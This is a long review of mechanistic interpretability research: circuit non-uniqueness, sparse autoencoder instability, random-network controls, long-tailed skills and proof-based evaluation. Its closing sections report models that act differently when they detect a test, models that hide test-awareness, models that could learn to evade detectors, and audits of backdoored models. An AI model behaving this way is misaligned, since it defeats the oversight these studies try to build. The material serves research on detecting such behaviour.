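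The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope that large models, which have to use the same weights for many tasks, have fewer explanations too. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly.

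### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, although nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each, in three models with one to two billion weights. The questions needed two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about only the first step. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France in this example) to the final one. In 17 of those 28, replacing the activations of either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to have this effect.

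Two such sets can be parts of the same mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and replacing any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. Replacing any four neurons then reverses the order, and there are 495 ways to choose four, even though all 12 contribute to the same sum. Yavuz's results look somewhat like this. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and separate sets were more common when the original lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the boundary between small and large after looking at some of the data, so this pattern needs another test.

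*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested more directly whether circuits that look different also work differently. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying a repeated sequence, and varied how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers trained to follow two separate rules.

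*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result. It varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. When two circuits differ in structure, it is therefore worth testing whether each works on the other's inputs and whether both respond to interventions in the same way. If so, they are probably variants of one explanation. If not, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

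### Features that depend on the autoencoder's seed

The same problem arises for the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Leask and colleagues had shown that the features change with the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs of the same size on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximise their average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. For one layer of Pythia-160m, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

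Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An easily interpreted feature therefore won't necessarily appear in another training run. Older SAE designs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across training runs than the newer TopK design.

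Two SAEs can also learn different features while capturing the same information. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle. One SAE could describe the circle with three features that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle, but the closest features across the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared.

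Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones varied from seed to seed, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, and new SAEs built mostly from stable features reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. So the disagreement between seeds is less damaging than one would expect from the 30% figure, but many of the features in a single SAE still depend on its seed.

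### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and lists methods that similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

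Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well it could use the description to recognise the tokens that activate the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. They fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred.

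The features of a random network are real, because random weights still pass on information about the input token. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that token, and a language model can describe it correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute the feature to training. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few.

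Researchers can turn this comparison into a statistical test. They apply the same method to many random networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks tested}}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. A probe could also estimate where a place is from Pythia's representation of the tokens in its name, before any layer had processed them. Random layers made this estimate worse, but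 the trained model's last layers did significantly better than random ones, so training had added geographical information.

The right comparison depends on the claim. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison supports the claim that the 12 neurons matter, but not that they store a particular fact. When Yavuz gave them their activations from questions about other capitals, the lead hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

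### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interchange interventions change the network and check its response, so they seem to offer more protection than descriptions do. They also require a map between the program's variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some set of activations that produces it.

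This is because the map itself can supply the intermediate step. Take a network that adds three numbers without ever computing $a+b$ as a separate step. Its activations identify all three numbers, so a huge lookup table could assign the right value of $a+b$ to each set of activations. To swap the sum from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the table could supply the activations for (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs 12, which matches the program's output after the same swap, so the test gives a perfect result even though the $a+b$ step exists only in the table.

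Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these models.

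A natural remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training, while accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps are only appropriate if the network stores its variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found nonlinear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but failing to find a variable with them doesn't prove that it is absent. Linear maps can also be too powerful. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, accuracy with a linear map was higher than the model's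 own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task.

Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail in the same way, because it has no entries for new inputs. But the new cases have to differ from the training cases in a relevant way. Before the researchers separated the names, the maps did well even on test sentences that weren't in their training data.

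### The same picture from different internals

The rival explanations so far have been of one network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same outputs and very different internals. Both draw the same nearly symmetric skull by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network as an ordinary layered network, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to draw the skull.

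Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel produces a picture that shows what the neuron does. In the Picbreeder network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

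Two networks can draw the same symmetric picture in different ways. Let $x$ be a pixel's horizontal position relative to the centre, negative on the left and positive on the right. One network could compute $|x|$ and use it to draw both halves. Another could draw each half with a separate set of neurons. Changing one weight could affect both halves in the first network but only one half in the second. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

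Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they looked at principal components instead of neurons, and when they changed many weights together in random directions. These checks matter because the trained network might be orderly in a rotated set of directions, like the network that mixed colour and shape across its two neurons. The evidence is still narrow, since it comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture, three pictures in all. For language models, they cite mistakes such as GPT-3 giving the correct total for pencils, pens and erasers but the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they point out that a newer model could give the right total every time and still be fractured. There is also contrary evidence, such as Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama uses one addition mechanism for both ordinary sums and months.

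Even so, the skull shows that we can't infer a network's structure from its outputs or from the structure of the task. Gradient descent matched every pixel of the skull without using its symmetry. So a tidy decomposition that reproduces a behaviour may describe a network that someone could have built rather than the one that training produced.

### Can several explanations be true at once?

Explanations at different levels of Marr's scheme can all be true of the same network. Méloux and colleagues accept this, which is why they compared only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. They also mention a harder case from physics, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

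On a pragmatic view, researchers could treat networks in the same way and accept any explanation that predicts the behaviour and helps to control it. This is reasonable when the rival explanations make the same predictions in every case we care about, but often we can't be sure that they do. In the example with A and B, the three circuits give the same output for every normal input, but their outputs can differ if something forces A to 1. An engineer who relied on the circuit with only B would expect that fault to be harmless.

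*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that survives the tests, just as scientists report a range of values instead of a single number. It also points out that adding new kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. This advice helps people who believe that a network has one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out. It also helps people who want a useful explanation, because they need to know where the alternatives disagree.

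### Would agreement across networks settle it?

If two decompositions fit one network equally well, we could look for both in networks trained from other seeds. Suppose that decomposition X keeps turning up and Y doesn't. How much this supports X depends on how often the method would report X if the networks didn't use it. If the networks are independent, then after $n$ of them in which the method reports X,

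$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{chance of reporting X if it is right}}{\text{chance of reporting X if it is wrong}}\right)^n.$$

If these chances are 90% and 30%, each network triples the odds, so five networks multiply the odds by 243. But if a biased method reports X 90% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand networks would leave the odds unchanged.

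SAEs have at least two biases of this kind. One comes from their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Every SAE in the collection it used turned out to have started from the same seed, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs did almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones even when their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

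The other bias favours common features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, although these SAEs explained 71% of the variance. Two such SAEs could therefore agree closely and still miss the same nine tenths of the features. The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found were also active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, so choosing features by their stability may strengthen this bias.

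Researchers can check for such biases by starting every SAE from a different seed, running the same comparison on random networks, and trying a second method that makes different assumptions. They can also use the first network's decomposition to predict the effects of interventions in a second network. They still have to find the corresponding parts in the second network, and a biased method might lead them to the wrong ones. But if they write down their predictions first, the second network's response can show that the predictions were wrong.

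Even an unbiased comparison can't settle every case. If every network contains both A and B, circuits with only one of them will recur equally often, so recurrence can't distinguish between them. Networks may also differ, as those that add with different frequencies do, so a decomposition that doesn't recur may still be right about the network it came from. If gradient descent tends to produce fractured representations, separately trained networks might all have them but break the problem up in different ways.

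## How much do the main contributors leave out, and does it matter?

Even if researchers agreed on how to divide a network, a short list of its most important parts might leave out most of what the network does. A short explanation can be nearly complete if ten parts account for nearly all of the network's behavior, but it will miss a lot if millions of parts each contribute a little.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

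Lillicrap and Kording illustrated the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can never lose. People have long tried to write down how to play Go well, but nobody has found a short set of rules that works. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules for good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. They roughly estimate that there are $10^{1600}$ reasonably likely games of Go. A rule that eliminates half of them leaves $5 \times 10^{1599}$, so it hardly helps.

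They expected networks for complicated tasks to resemble Go, because the world is full of details that don't follow from anything simpler. Adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. To match people, a network would need many such facts about each of thousands of kinds of object. Other researchers had shrunk ImageNet classifiers, but not readily below about 100,000 weights, and people couldn't understand the smaller networks either.

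Lillicrap and Kording also rejected a comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. In a brain, each cell may be unique and may still carry the effects of old experiences. The same is plausibly true of the weights in a trained network.

They recommended explaining how a network learns instead. The network's design, the error it is trained to reduce and its learning rule fit into a few short formulas. The rest comes from the training data, which nobody can compress in the same way. Learning mechanics, the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for, follows a similar strategy. Such a theory wouldn't explain why a single network gives the particular answers it does.

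Evidence since 2019 supports the pessimism about whole networks more than that about their parts. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of the time would claim to understand GPT-2 well. Researchers have since traced particular behaviours in GPT-2 and in much larger models, but nobody has a short description of everything a language model does. Even when a task has a short solution, the way a network does it may not have a short explanation. Language models, for example, add numbers using many small rules.

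A long explanation can still be useful if, as with a dictionary, people can look up the part they need. For a network, this works only if the relevant parts are readable and there aren't too many of them. Shone and Dunlap found some evidence that these parts are readable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The number of parts is a bigger problem, because a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token.

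### How long is the tail?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a model that makes it possible to estimate how heavy the tail is. They assume that a network's abilities consist of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given skill or not. They rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token, and assume that the frequency of skill $k$ follows a power law:

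$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A small $\alpha$ means a heavy tail. If a network has learned only the first $n$ skills, the share of cases that depend on the others is

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

Michaud and colleagues used this sum to explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even if it learns each skill suddenly. The same sum applies to explanations. If we explain the $n$ most common skills, the share of cases we can't explain also falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. To halve that share, we have to multiply $n$ by $2^{1/\alpha}$. This is 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but about 1,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The table gives the share that remains unexplained:

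| Skills explained | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.083$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 75% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 47% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 24% | 30% |

The last column uses the value that Michaud and colleagues estimated from the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes. With this value, we would have to explain about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the share of unexplained cases, and explaining a million skills would still leave 30% of cases unexplained.

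Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies more directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those that would change the weights in similar ways during training. In many groups, the tokens seemed to involve the same skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups implied an $\alpha$ of about 0.24, which would reduce the factor from 4,200 to 18. But they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. An $\alpha$ of 0.44 would give a factor of about 5, and 0.04 would give more than 30 million. We therefore have some reason to expect a heavy tail in language models, but hardly know how heavy it is.

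The model may also be wrong to assume that each prediction depends on one skill. For most tokens, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. Skills may also share parts, as when Claude uses one addition feature for both sums and publication years. Explaining a shared part would help explain many skills, so an explanation of the network could be shorter than a list of its skills.

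Even when a network has a heavy tail across all its skills, any one skill can still have a short explanation. For example, 200 neurons account for verb agreement in Llama. The tail matters most to someone who wants to understand the whole network, or who doesn't know in advance which skill will cause problems.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the part left out is the reconstruction error, and its cost is the rise in the model's loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured this cost for GPT-4 and an SAE of 16 million features. The result was 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity, which compares the damage with what happens when zeros replace the activations:

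$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss in each case. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

The two figures are compatible because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 when zeros replace the activations, and 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The fidelity is $9.8/10 = 98\%$. But if training with a tenth of the computing power also gives a loss of 2.2, then leaving out the last 2% raises the loss as much as cutting the computing power by 90%. Much of what makes a large model better than a small one may be in the part that the SAE leaves out.

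Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), the error follows a power law in the number of features, and larger language models need more features to reach the same error.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah estimated how many features might be missing. An SAE with 13 million features had found some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah supposed there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter, and thought it might be practically impossible to find features beyond some level of rarity.

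This estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop as a combination of features for its street, its name and coffee, in which case a smaller dictionary might be enough. Nobody knows how much of the error comes from rare features and how much from describing the activations in the wrong way.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to measure understanding. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

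The experiment used 151 small transformers, trained from different seeds to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no MLP block, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives relative to the other numbers rises by a factor of about 3.4.

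There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. One proof simply runs the network on all of them, which requires no understanding. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so they can treat all sufficiently small numbers together. The average results were:

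| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. In effect, this ablates the unexplained parts by replacing them with the most harmful possible values.

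Small errors can ruin such a proof even if they do no harm in practice. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 and an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each adding or subtracting 0.1 from that lead. If their signs are independent and random, their total is usually between −2 and 2 and almost never reverses the order. But if all 100 are negative, they subtract 10, which is enough to reverse it. Unless the explanation shows why this can't happen, the proof has to allow for it and can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead.

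Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, was about 620 times as strong as the next. But they then simplified each of the matrices that produce the scores. When they assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that such errors often don't build up for reasons that have no short explanation.

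More layers make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the approach to the features of crosscoders. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the bound on the error after layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + t_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a change and $t_\ell$ is the new error from treating its features one at a time. If $K_\ell$ is 2 in each of ten layers, the bound on an early error grows by a factor of 1,024. The new error comes from features that meet at the same neuron. For instance, if one feature contributes 1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the neuron's activation is 0. Considering the features separately would give 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and a total of 1.

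No large language model has a useful guarantee of this kind, but proofs can still help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) re-examines networks that combine rearrangements, for which earlier researchers had proposed conflicting algorithms. It argues that the earlier explanations are incomplete, and its own explanation gives shorter proofs of better guarantees.

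Researchers can also settle for weaker claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that a statement holds under all small changes to a single input, for example that the same tokens keep receiving the most attention. Such a certificate is stronger than a test on that input alone but doesn't cover very different inputs. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst.

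### Rare behaviours and the choice of inputs

Suppose an explanation is right about 99.99% of the requests a model receives and completely wrong about the rest. Its average score is excellent, but if the model answers 100 million requests a day, the explanation is wrong 10,000 times a day. Those could be the cases in which the model helps someone write malicious software.

Average loss can hide failures in the same way. Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9% rise in average loss after ablating most neurons. If the loss had been 2 bits per token, this would be a rise of 0.058 bits. Every token might have become slightly harder to predict, or the loss might have risen by 5.8 bits on one token in 100, cutting its probability to about a fiftieth of what it was, and stayed the same on the other 99. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although the second would be much worse for someone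 who cares about the affected tokens.

The choice of inputs matters even before any averaging. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about the recent results on neurons. An explanation is largely meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so it isn't enough for neurons to look simple on familiar text. The post proposes testing them on nonsense, odd tokens that make models misbehave, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It doesn't report any such tests, so it gives a reason for caution but no evidence that the results would fail.

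Older studies show that this can happen. In one from 2021, the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT had a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. In 2023, DeepMind researchers found the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that answered multiple-choice questions. Those parts performed worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

A researcher can make a behaviour look easier to explain by choosing a narrower set of inputs, such as sentences that all follow one template. How impressive a small circuit is therefore depends on the variety of inputs it covers. It helps to report the score for each kind of input as well as the average, and to look for inputs where the explanation fails.

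### How complete should an explanation be?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) see the missing part as a reason to give up on explaining networks from their components. They compare AI models to the weather and living things, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. Because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

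They add that more than a decade of research has produced almost no practical benefit. They prefer to study representations spread over many neurons, which researchers can use to change traits such as honesty without knowing the mechanism.

The argument about terabytes is a convincing objection to explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but few researchers expect to do that. They may need only a paragraph about one behaviour, or a long reference work that they can search. The argument about unusual cases also applies to the alternative, because a single direction for honesty is a very short summary and may fail in the same cases that a circuit would miss.

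Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a milder conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. SAEs still had substantial errors, which showed "no signs of going away", and self-repair made ablations hard to interpret. Models had also begun to use tools and write long chains of reasoning, whereas most circuits explain only how a model predicts a single token. The team now starts with the simplest method that might work and judges methods by whether they help with a measurable safety-related task.

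Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted the direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little of how the model recognised a test, and SAEs did no better than the simple method. The DeepMind team had also expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

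This is strong evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but weaker evidence against seeking more complete understanding, which might have proved useful later. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so a demand for quick results would have discouraged work on both. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

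Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the original aim four days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger lets a programmer see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI systems will differ from current ones, and that if we know why a safety method works, we have a better chance of noticing when it's about to stop working.

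Gao cites much smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit have a total of 1,664 channels, and the circuit leaves out the MLP blocks. Sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and their circuits pass a somewhat stricter test. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the sparse models were trained to be interpretable. Gao also acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, but thinks this shows that the field has clear goals.

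One commenter doubted that the aim makes sense. Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which means dealing with all of its detail. Gross and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their proofs about a network with a single attention head. The commenter argued that if we settle for good but uncertain answers, the ambitious approach isn't very different from the pragmatic one. Another commenter saw one remaining difference, which is that a deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade. If developers train a model against a partial detector, it may learn to hide what the detector is meant to find.

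In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved in the pragmatic direction. The team used to focus on decomposing models completely, and now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that people need explanations of misbehaviour that has already happened. The change reflects urgency as much as disappointment. Meanwhile, Cammarata and others at Goodfire have become more hopeful about studying a network's own parts, so the field isn't moving in one direction.

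### An audit with a partial explanation

A November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap shows how an incomplete account can be enough. They wanted to find hidden behaviours that developers or attackers might add to a model through further training. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the version from before that training, so they could leave unexplained anything the two versions shared.

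They tested this on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which produce a behaviour only when a trigger appears. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. The comparison helped identify the neurons behind the new behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also developed ways to find the behaviour from the weights.

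They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models did worse on questions about the subject, as intended. But their neurons suggested that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, which the test scores alone wouldn't have revealed.

This approach requires the earlier version of the model for comparison, and it can't find problems that the earlier version already had. Other partial methods don't need a comparison. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.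 The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

In all of these audits, researchers were looking for evidence of a problem. They could confirm a suspicious finding by intervening on the model, even if they couldn't explain the rest of it. Showing that a model has no hidden problem is much harder, because the problem could be in the part they didn't explain. Barez and colleagues also see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing that a model is safe.
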